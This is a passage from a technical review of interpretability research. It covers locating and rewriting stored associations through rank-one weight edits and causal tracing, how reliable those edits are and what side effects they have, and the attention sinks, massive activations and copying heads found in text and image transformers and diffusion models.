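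Kneifl and colleagues add that their probes detect physical states but don't test whether the laws relating those states hold. Vafa and colleagues found the same gap in the orbit model, which predicted positions well without anything like Newton's law. This gap may also help explain why video generators still produce physically impossible motion even when speed and gravity can be decoded from their activations.

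## Finding and rewriting stored associations

Ablation, steering and probe-guided edits change a network's activations while it produces one output, but leave its weights unchanged. Editing the weights changes every later output. If researchers can locate the weights behind a rule, such as what a church tower has at its top, and replace that rule without disturbing others, they seem to have shown where the network stores it, though this conclusion is disputed. Weight editing is also the clearest case of a method moving between images and text, because much the same algebra works for both.

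Rewriting stored associations came to prominence with images. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited a StyleGANv2 network trained on photographs of churches. One edit made treetops grow out of the towers, another put crowds in front of the buildings, and a third removed the watermark text that the network had learned to draw. To make such an edit, a user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into a second, and marks a few similar places where the change should also apply. In a network that generates horses, a user pasted a rider's helmet onto one horse's head and marked several other heads. The edited network then drew hats on many kinds of horses in many poses.

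To teach the network a general rule from the pasted examples, Bau and colleagues change a single layer and allow its weights to move in only one direction. They report that retraining the whole network fails, because with so many adjustable weights it can match the examples without learning the rule.

### The rank-one update

That direction comes from an idea of the early 1970s, the linear associative memory. A matrix W can store pairs of vectors, each made up of a key k and a value v, so that multiplying W by a key returns roughly the matching value. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the matrix

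W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + ...

returns every value exactly, because multiplying by one key cancels all the terms that belong to the others. A matrix that takes in N numbers has room for only N such keys. With more keys than that, some of them overlap, and the best matrix is the one with the smallest total squared error.

In the GAN, a layer's key is the vector that the earlier layers produce at one image location, and the value is the small patch of output that the layer produces there. For a layer that turns 512 channels into 256 with 3 × 3 filters, each key has 512 numbers and each value has 256 × 9 = 2,304. Bau and colleagues found that one key tends to match similar places in many images.

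To derive the update, put all the stored keys into the columns of a matrix K and their values into the columns of V. The original weights W₀ minimise ‖V − WK‖², so they satisfy

W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new weights W₁ should minimise the same error, but must also turn one chosen key k* into a new value v*. Adding this requirement as a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

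Write C for KKᵀ, which measures how strongly the keys vary together and is proportional to their covariance if they average zero. Replacing VKᵀ with W₀C and multiplying by the inverse of C gives

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The requirement W₁k* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The change to the weights is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Each row of the weight matrix moves along the direction C⁻¹k*, which depends only on the keys, and the new value affects only how far each row moves.

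A two-dimensional example shows how the update affects other keys. Let W₀ and C both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged, and let the new value for the key (1, 0) be (0, 1). Then Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
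| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit leaves the value of the key at right angles to the edited one unchanged, but it also changes the value of the key that overlaps with the edited one. If (1, 0) stood for tower tops and (0.6, 0.8) for chimneys, an edit meant only for tower tops would alter chimneys too.

The matrix C reduces this spillover for keys that the network uses often. Suppose the memory also holds nine copies of the key (0.6, 0.8). The same edit then changes that key's output only to about (0.51, 0.89), but the spillover moves to the rarer key (0, 1), whose output changes to about (0.64, 0.36). When there are more keys than dimensions, no choice of direction can protect all of them.

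Real layers include nonlinear steps after the multiplication, so the formula for Λ no longer holds exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k* and find Λ by optimisation.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the same update to networks that recognise images and measured its side effects. Using one picture of a police van with snow pasted over the road, they made a classifier treat snowy roads like ordinary ones. The classifier then became better at recognising other vehicles on snow, whereas fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. On 246 test images with snow, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, a loss of three images. A classifier does not generate anything, but the small loss shows that the update can be fairly specific in a real network.

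### Tracing a fact through GPT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, carried the method over to language, with credit to the GAN work for its solution. A fact in their sense links a subject to an object through a relation, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". Nobody can point at the right place in a language model as a user points at a horse's head, so they first had to find out where to edit. For this they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

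1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with its clean value.

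The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

Meng and colleagues also restored the contributions of attention and of the MLPs separately. At the subject's last token, the MLPs had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more in the late layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from there. When they held the MLPs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state, restoring an early layer at that token no longer helped, which suggests that the early layers act through the MLPs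 above them.

They inferred from these results that the MLPs in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one such MLP as an associative memory. The key is the list of activations inside the MLP at the subject's last token, averaged over several random preceding texts. To find the value, they search for a vector that makes the new answer likely when the MLP outputs it, while penalizing changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The table compares the two versions.

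| | GAN | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Weights edited | One convolutional layer | Second matrix of one MLP |
| Key | Vector at an image location | Activations at the subject's last token |
| New value | Features of the object that the user pasted | Vector that makes the new answer likely |
| Calculation of Λ | Optimisation | The exact formula |

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer in 99.8 per cent of cases. Simple fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6 per cent, so success on the edited sentence is weak evidence by itself. CounterFact, a harder set of deliberately false facts, provides stronger evidence. Meng and colleagues report that on this set ROME also changed the answers to paraphrases and left answers about related subjects unchanged, while other methods did only one of the two.

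### Tracing a style through Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the embedding of a phrase such as "Van Gogh", so that the model produced a picture without that style. They then restored the clean activations of one layer at every denoising step. They used the CLIP model to measure how well the finished picture matched the original caption, instead of measuring a word's probability. They did this for objects, styles, colours and actions, testing the U-Net and the text encoder separately.

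In the U-Net, which has 70 layers by the paper's count, no single region stood out. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back a style but not an object, a colour or an action. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for actions. Cross-attention otherwise had little effect, even though the prompt enters the U-Net through it.

In the text encoder, by contrast, a single state restored the picture for all four kinds of property. This state was the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. Basu and colleagues could remove a style or an object, or update an outdated fact, in under a second by editing only this layer with a closed-form formula.

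| Network | Where restoring an activation helps most |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLPs in the middle layers, at the subject's last token |
| CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion | First self-attention layer, at the subject's last token |
| U-Net of Stable Diffusion | Many layers, and different ones for different properties |

The token is the same in both text networks, but the component and the depth differ. The token might be the same because both architectures have a causal mask, which makes the last token of a name the earliest position with access to the whole name.

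A year later, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on more models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also had a single causal state in its text encoder, but Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd did not. DeepFloyd uses a T5 encoder and Stable Diffusion XL combines two CLIP encoders, so the finding may hold only for generators with one CLIP encoder. In the U-Nets, about 5 per cent of Stable Diffusion XL's layers had a causal effect, and none of DeepFloyd's had a strong one.

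Next, in a different intervention, the researchers gave most cross-attention layers a prompt that included "in the style of" a particular artist, and gave a few neighbouring layers the same prompt without the artist. They looked for the smallest group of layers where this change removed the style. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers were enough. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, groups of three to five controlled a given property.

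This result need not contradict the earlier finding that cross-attention hardly matters, because the two interventions test different things. Restoring a layer tests whether that layer alone can bring the style back, while withholding the artist's name from a layer tests whether the picture keeps the style without it. In the restoring test, the noisy prompt still enters through all the other cross-attention layers at every denoising step and may outweigh the one clean layer. A low score in that test is therefore weak evidence that a layer is unimportant.

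### Recalling a fact and rendering a style

Part of the contrast between GPT and Stable Diffusion probably comes from their different tasks. The prompt about the Space Needle does not contain the word "Seattle", so GPT has to supply it, and that one word completes the answer. A prompt for a painting in the style of Van Gogh already names the style, but the generator has to turn that name into brushwork across the whole picture over many steps. This would probably involve more layers even if both networks stored associations in the same way.

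A prompt such as "the British monarch" is closer to GPT's task, because the picture has to show a person the prompt does not name. Basu and colleagues included such prompts in their 2024 experiments and found no typical location for facts across three image generators. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same pair of layers controlled facts and objects, while a later pair controlled style. In Stable Diffusion XL, the layers controlling facts started at the same point as those controlling style, far from the layers for objects. In DeepFloyd, the location varied by prompt, with layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the president of the United States. The association may also come from the text encoder, in which case the cross-attention layers only pass it on.

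Language models show a similar variety when the task goes beyond naming a city. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while concrete instances of it had theirs in layers 13 to 15, all at the subject's last token. The idea that knowledge is concentrated in text models and spread out in image models is therefore based partly on comparing the simplest kind of fact with a much more diffuse visual property.

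### Whether tracing predicts where editing works

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J and 652 facts that the model had answered correctly. They traced each fact separately, edited it with ROME at different layers, and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

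At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

The average edit achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing therefore has little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failure at the last layer. It is more telling that edits work at almost every layer. According to tracing, many facts are stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 with ROME still overrides them.

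This weakens Meng and colleagues' original argument that inserting a new fact with both generalisation and specificity would demonstrate a detailed understanding of how the model stores facts. If an edit succeeds in many places, its success in one of them doesn't show that the original fact was there. Edits probably succeed in many places because each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a strong new value can outweigh the old one wherever the old one enters. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, which fits part of what Hase and colleagues found.

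Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing task to test whether its form caused the mismatch. In one, the edit had to restore the true answer from a noisy subject, as tracing does. Tracing effects in that variant were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that tracing can identify a single layer. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* points out that the usual procedure restores about ten layers at once, so it can indicate only a range. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt can change which layer tracing identifies. For the Eiffel Tower and Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. These few examples are not a systematic survey, but the variation matters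 because an edit to one layer has to work for every wording.

Tracing results are more stable when averaged over many facts, and researchers still use these averages to choose a range of layers. *Moir* (2026) traced three newer families of language model and found the effect most concentrated in Qwen3, earliest in Llama 3.1 and most spread out in OLMo2. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the original pattern on Gemma 2 and edited layers 3 to 10, but it also compared eight candidate ranges by editing 1,000 facts in each. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to the multimodal model Gemma 3 were 95.22 per cent reliable with layers chosen by tracing and 94.77 per cent reliable with the last three layers. The gap was wider on one measure of generalisation, at 75.01 against 70.90. Tracing seems somewhat useful for finding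 a reasonable range of layers, but it helps little in deciding where to edit a particular fact.

### Facts in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models have no causal mask, so every position has access to the whole name from the start. If the mask were the only reason tracing points to the subject's last token, the effect should disappear in these models.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and in an autoregressive model of matching size for each. In all four, the effects peaked in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Dream started from the weights of the autoregressive Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. The peaks were weaker and broader in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted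 with similar confidence.

Edits also worked best at the subject's last token. The best layers overlapped with those that tracing indicated but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers and inserts many facts at once.

The edits worked less well when the new answer was longer than one token. Suppose the edit should change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami". The procedure looks for a value that makes both words likely when both positions are masked. During generation, however, a diffusion model fills one position first and then predicts the other from the partly filled answer, a case the edit was not optimised for. An autoregressive model avoids this mismatch because the procedure already scores each word given the ones before it. As answers got longer, the success rate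 fell much more steeply in the diffusion models than in the autoregressive ones. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation recovered most of the loss.

This problem would not have shown up on CounterFact, because about 98 per cent of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA. For text, the place to edit was the same for both methods of generation, but the editing procedure had to change. Image diffusion models also pass through many intermediate states, so an edit optimised for only one state could fail similarly.

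### Diffusion transformers and memorised pictures

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) extended the search to three newer image generators, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. For each block of layers, they measured how much attention to a concept's words changed the vectors at the image positions. They then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt ("a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert") and checked whether the concept vanished from the picture.

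The results differed between models and between concepts. SANA concentrated most concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, withholding the concept from a few blocks removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more readily than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove about 80 per cent of the artists' styles, but removing Picasso's took six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve. Van Gogh's style had also been hard to isolate in the neurons of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

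Zarei and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only the selected blocks adds or removes a concept with less harm to other images than fine-tuning all the blocks. This is useful in practice, but given the GPT-J results, it is weak evidence of where the concept is stored. Their measure finds the blocks where a word most influences the picture, but the network's knowledge of Van Gogh's brushwork may be stored in later layers that process the output of those blocks.

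*Finding DoRI* (2025) argues that whole training pictures memorised by a diffusion model have no fixed location in the network. Some methods try to remove such a picture by pruning the weights that seem responsible for it. *Finding DoRI* reports that other text embeddings can still produce the picture after pruning, and that these embeddings are widely scattered and lead to different activations inside the network. Different pruning methods also select different weights for the same picture. Fine-tuning without assuming a location removed the pictures more reliably. As with the reworded prompts about the Eiffel Tower, a location found with one input did not hold for another input that leads to the same output.

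### Side effects of editing

Problems like the overlapping key in the worked example also occur in real models. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that edits guided by causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts, and proposes selecting individual neurons to edit instead. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a failure that can occur when the prompt mentions the edited fact. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model may also answer "Paris" if a prompt mentions the Space Needle's new location and then asks where another building is.

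Edited facts may also differ internally from learned ones. *STEAM* (2025) compared their activations layer by layer and found that they follow clearly separate paths. The activations for learned facts spread out in the deeper layers, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model connects these facts with other knowledge. If so, an edited model can give the new answer without drawing the conclusions that follow from it.

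AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to prevent spillover by allowing only updates that return zero for every key in a sample of facts to be preserved. In the two-dimensional example, preserving the key (0, 1) leaves one permitted direction, (1, 0). Preserving (0.6, 0.8) as well leaves none, so no edit is possible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but they can also run out of permitted directions.

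*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tested how far this protection extends. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 99.25 per cent of cases, close to the figure originally reported. The score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 89.48 to 68.96 per cent, so the edits still affected some of those facts despite the constraint. The method also largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, perhaps because their layers are built differently.

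After 5,000 edits, all four models in the longer test preferred the new answer in only 48 to 49 per cent of cases, which is about chance. Suresh and Hariharan do not rule out an error in the evaluation. Running out of permitted directions could also explain the drop, but it does not fit GPT-J's return to 97.83 per cent after 10,000 edits. Other abilities declined too. Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

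The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, while their scores for the edited facts were still excellent. Those scores compare the probabilities of two candidate answers, and a model can rank the two correctly even if it can no longer write a sensible sentence about either. The released code had a fault in the function that generates text, but replacing that function improved the output of only the unedited models, so the cause of the incoherence is still unclear.

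## Attention sinks and copying heads: similar patterns, tested for function

Two networks can show the same internal pattern but use it for different things. Transformers for text and for images both have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention from many heads, regardless of what the tokens mean. Sinks often occur with massive activations, which are far larger than the rest and appear in a few fixed dimensions. Language models also develop copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeat what followed it. Researchers have tested what sinks and copying heads do by removing them and by changing the architecture or training.

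### Why attention collects on an uninformative token

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to it. Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2023 that attention sinks form for this reason. According to the summary in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the head must place its spare attention on some token, and early tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them.

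Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens and none is relevant, so each has a score of 0. Softmax gives each token a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the model's running sum. If one of the ten, the attention sink, always scores 5, its weight becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94. As long as the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. A relevant token with a score of 10 would still take over 99 per cent of the attention, so the sink suppresses the head's output only when there is no good match.

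Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models turn the first token into a sink:

1. The causal mask allows the first token to attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which moves its vector towards one particular direction.
2. An early MLP strongly amplifies vectors that point in this direction, but only in a few dimensions. This produces the massive activations.
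3. Because each layer adds its output to the running sum, the large values persist until a layer near the end cancels them with equally large values of the opposite sign.
4. Before each attention block, a normalisation step divides the vector by its length. The few huge numbers dominate the result, and everything else about the token shrinks to almost nothing.
5. The token's key is now nearly the same in every text, so a head can learn queries that match it by default.

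The normalisation step computes √d · h / ‖h‖ for a vector h with d numbers. With four numbers, (1000, 3, −2, 1) becomes about (2, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002), and (1000, −1, 4, 2) becomes about (2, −0.002, 0.008, 0.004). The vectors for two different tokens end up almost identical. In each of seven models, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the start of a text, so the identity of the first word hardly matters either.

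### Massive activations without sinks, and sinks without massive activations

This account describes how trained models work, but it doesn't show that sinks need massive activations. To test whether they do, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one thing at a time. In the table, lower perplexity means better prediction, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

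| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A squashing function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions with long contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Attention sinks and very large activations don't require each other. Extra normalisation cut the largest activation by 86 per cent, but the sinks remained. The model with the squashing function had the highest sink ratio in the table, even though that function acts on each number separately and so can't make different tokens identical in the way described above. The model still used the first token as its default, but through some other mechanism. Training on long contexts produced activations ten times as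 large but far fewer sinks.

In a finished model, massive activations and attention sinks are still connected. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations arise in a single layer and that sinks appear in the next one. When they masked some of the dimensions that feed the massive activations into attention, the sinks became weaker but did not disappear. This is compatible with the training experiments, since a model may depend on the route it learned even if another would have worked. In one test, on Qwen3-4B, the masking also raised scores on five benchmarks, but by less than one percentage point each.

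The best evidence of what sinks do comes from adding a gate to each head. The gate multiplies the head's output by a number that depends on the current activations, so the model can reduce that output directly. With this gate, sinks nearly vanished and prediction was no worse. A gate that depended only on a token's position left the sink ratio at 41.1 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a learned substitute for a gate that responds to the input.

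They also suggest that a model needs a sink to let a head ignore distant text, since nearby words are often enough to predict the next word. This would explain the effect of training only on predictions made at positions 1,024 to 4,096.

The same architecture produced many sinks or few depending on the training data, so architecture alone does not force sinks to appear. But sinks arise because of softmax, which is part of the architecture, and small heads limit them. With only 8 numbers per head instead of 128, the sink ratio was 4.1 per cent, probably because the head had too little room to keep the sink's key distinct from the others. Massive activations depend more directly on a design choice, since changing the normalisation removed most of them without raising perplexity.

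### Removing sinks from diffusion models

Removing sinks from a trained autoregressive model can severely damage its output, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli et al., 2025) reports that sinks also form in masked diffusion language models, but that they often move from one denoising step to the next and that masking them does little harm. Sinks may still be useful in these models, since *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports consistent improvements from replacing the moving sink with an extra token in a fixed position.

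Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, ran a similar test on image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 3. They defined a sink as the token that receives the most attention on average. If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to token j, and there are N positions, the average is

m_j = (A_1j + A_2j + ... + A_Nj) / N

Wu and Summa found the token with the highest m for each head and denoising step. They subtracted 10,000 from its scores before the softmax, which reduced its weight to practically zero. They generated images from each of 553 prompts with and without this change, starting from the same noise.

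CLIP-T measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and HPS-v2 predicts which picture people would prefer. LPIPS measures how different the altered picture looks from the original and is 0 when the two are identical.

| Tokens suppressed | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token in layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Top token in layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
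| Top five tokens in layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

All three changes in CLIP-T are below 0.002, the threshold Wu and Summa had set for treating a change as negligible. A separate test, in which another model answers questions about the picture, also found no effect. They then tested 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion XL and again detected no change in how well the images matched the prompts.

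The images did look different, though. In a more aggressive version of the test, which suppressed the same token in every head of the layer, suppressing a sink changed the image much more than suppressing a random token (LPIPS of 0.347 versus 0.053). When Wu and Summa suppressed ten or more sink tokens, predicted preference fell further than it did with the same number of random tokens, while CLIP-T remained stable.

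They regard the change in appearance as movement within the range of images the model can produce, but by their own figures it appears larger than ordinary variation. The Fréchet inception distance between the original and altered sets was 432 to 996, compared with 115 for a new random seed and 331 for a different sampling method. If these comparisons used similar numbers of images, removing sinks systematically changes the general look of the output.

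These tokens are sinks only in the loose sense that they receive the most attention, and they may still be informative. In 47,999 of 48,000 recorded cases they belong to the text prompt, but Wu and Summa leave open whether they are content words, punctuation or padding. They note that their definition favours text tokens, because image positions, which do most of the attending, greatly outnumber text positions. The top token in layer 12 received about 9.5 per cent of the attention.

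Even a token with no meaning of its own can carry important information. Some image generators put fixed wording around every prompt, and *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that certain heads use the tokens in this wording to hold the identity of the object to be drawn. Intervening on the early heads was enough to swap one object for another, while intervening on only the middle ones had almost no effect. Other heads attend almost entirely between image positions and make the picture spatially coherent. If object identity enters the image early, suppressing a token in layer 12 may come too late to affect it. Wu and Summa's result therefore shows that the picture can match the prompt without these tokens in the layers they tested, but not that the tokens are unnecessary throughout the network.

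### Massive activations and fine detail in images

Diffusion transformers also have massive activations, but in a different arrangement. *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. In Stable Diffusion 3, the massive activations are in dimension 810 at every image position, rather than at a few special tokens. They stayed close to 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew as generation removed noise.

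Their source is different too. Each block updates the activations z by

z_new = z + α · D(z, t)

where D is the block's computation, t is the time step and α is a list of scaling factors, one for each dimension. A small network computes α from the time step and the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, α has a sharp peak at dimension 810, which accounts for the location of the massive activations.

To see what massive activations do, Gan and colleagues set them to zero in one layer and used automatic scores to compare the resulting pictures with the originals. On two measures of how well a picture matched its prompt, the altered version won 46.2 and 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, so the two versions were about equal. On two measures of visual quality, it won only 2.8 and 7.8 per cent. The objects and layout stayed the same, but textures and small parts such as eyes and hair were visibly worse.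 Gan and colleagues conclude that massive activations drive the synthesis of local detail.

As a control, Gan and colleagues also disturbed the same number of other dimensions, which had much less effect (*Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). This control matched the number of dimensions but not the size of the change, and setting an activation of 150 to zero is a far greater disturbance than zeroing an ordinary one. It also affects the rest of the vector, because the next normalisation step divides by a measure of the vector's overall size, so removing the largest number makes all the others larger. The damage to fine detail could partly reflect this disruption, and a control that changed other dimensions by the same total amount would help show whether it does.

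Vision transformers, which recognise images rather than generate them, have a third arrangement. Darcet and colleagues reported in 2024 that very large activations appear at a few background positions, where the network seems to store information about the whole image. They proposed adding extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead. Wu and Summa describe later work by Jiang and colleagues, who moved the large activations into an added token without retraining the network. The function therefore doesn't depend on a particular position in the image.

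| | Language model | Vision transformer | Diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where massive activations occur | First token and some punctuation | A few background positions | All image positions |
| Main influence on them | Position in the text | Position signals in the input | Time step |
| Proposed role | Help to make a token a default for attention | Store information about the whole image | Support fine detail |

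In all three cases, a few values are far larger than the rest, but the cases differ in where these values occur, what produces them and, apparently, what they do. The shared name is therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Training language models with different normalisation showed how far their design is responsible for these values. The same kind of experiment on a diffusion transformer, with a different way of feeding in the time step, would show whether generating fine detail requires massive activations or whether current models just happen to use them for it.

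Wu and Summa also mention a 2026 proof by Ran-Milo that softmax attention needs sinks for tasks in which a head must do nothing until a trigger appears. Generating an image from a prompt may not involve such tasks. Copying in a language model seems more like such a task, since a head should copy only when the current word has occurred before.

### How an induction head copies

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour. In a text of the form A B ... A, it attends to the B and makes B more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers:

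1. At the word "sat", a head in an early layer attends to the previous position and adds the information that the preceding word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer computes its query from the word "cat". The key at "sat" now contains "preceded by cat", so the two match.
3. The later head copies the value at "sat" to the current position, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

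*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer is not enough because "sat" and the second "cat" share no information at the start, so the early head has to create that shared information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this K-composition, meaning that one head's output becomes part of another head's key.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, during a short stretch of training in which the model also becomes much better at using its context. They measured this ability by how much better the model predicts the 500th word of a text than the 50th. As *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts, the initial evidence came from models with one to three layers and no MLPs, where removing the heads impaired the ability. The weights of large models are much harder to analyse, so Olsson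 and colleagues identified the heads there by their copying behaviour. It is less certain whether induction heads also account for more general learning from context. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, are a rival explanation.

Building a copying module into a transformer reduces the number of induction heads that training produces. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models and tested them on random sequences repeated once. At a length of 128 tokens, the modified models copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. The gate had a similar effect on sinks. In both cases, training had produced a substitute for something the architecture lacked, which fits the functions that researchers had proposed for sinks and induction heads.

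### Copying in both directions

Unlike an autoregressive model, a masked diffusion language model can use words on both sides of a gap, and the passage it has to copy from may come before or after that gap. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small autoregressive and diffusion models on the same text, with the same architecture except for the attention mask. They tested the models on random sequences repeated once, so that only copying could give the right answer. They measured how much the log probability of the correct word rose compared with a sequence without the repetition. A score of 3 means that repetition makes the correct word e³, or about 20, times as likely.

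Neither kind of model could copy with one layer, but both learned to copy abruptly with two or three layers, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 of 250,000 training steps. The diffusion models copied about equally well from earlier and later text, with scores of 4.13 and 4.07 in the two-layer models.

The circuit resembles an induction head extended to both sides. In the first layer, one head records the word before each position and another records the word after it. Heads in the next layer compare the words around the gap with those around other positions in the text, and copy the word from the matching position. Removing either of the main first-layer heads lowered the score by about 2 in the two-layer models.

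Catruna and Radoi also gave the models conflicting evidence. The models had to fill a gap between X and Y, where one earlier passage contained A after X and another contained B before Y. They gave A and B almost equal probability. Removing the head that records the preceding word shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the other head shifted it towards A. Each ablation changed the prediction in the expected direction instead of just making it worse, which is strong evidence for the proposed roles.

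An autoregressive model can compute its query from the current word, but every gap in a diffusion model holds the same mask token, which contains no information about the missing word. The first-layer heads must therefore also supply the query at the gap.

The diffusion models' advantage came from access to more context. With four words visible on the left of the gap and none on the right, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive ones. With both sides visible, the diffusion models scored 4.39.

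### A noise level that nobody supplied

Image diffusion models usually receive the time step as an input, and in diffusion transformers it controls the size of the massive activations. Catruna and Radoi's models did not receive the time step, but they computed a substitute, the share of masked words. A linear probe could not recover this share from a single position's input, but after the first attention layer it explained 82 to 91 per cent of its variance.

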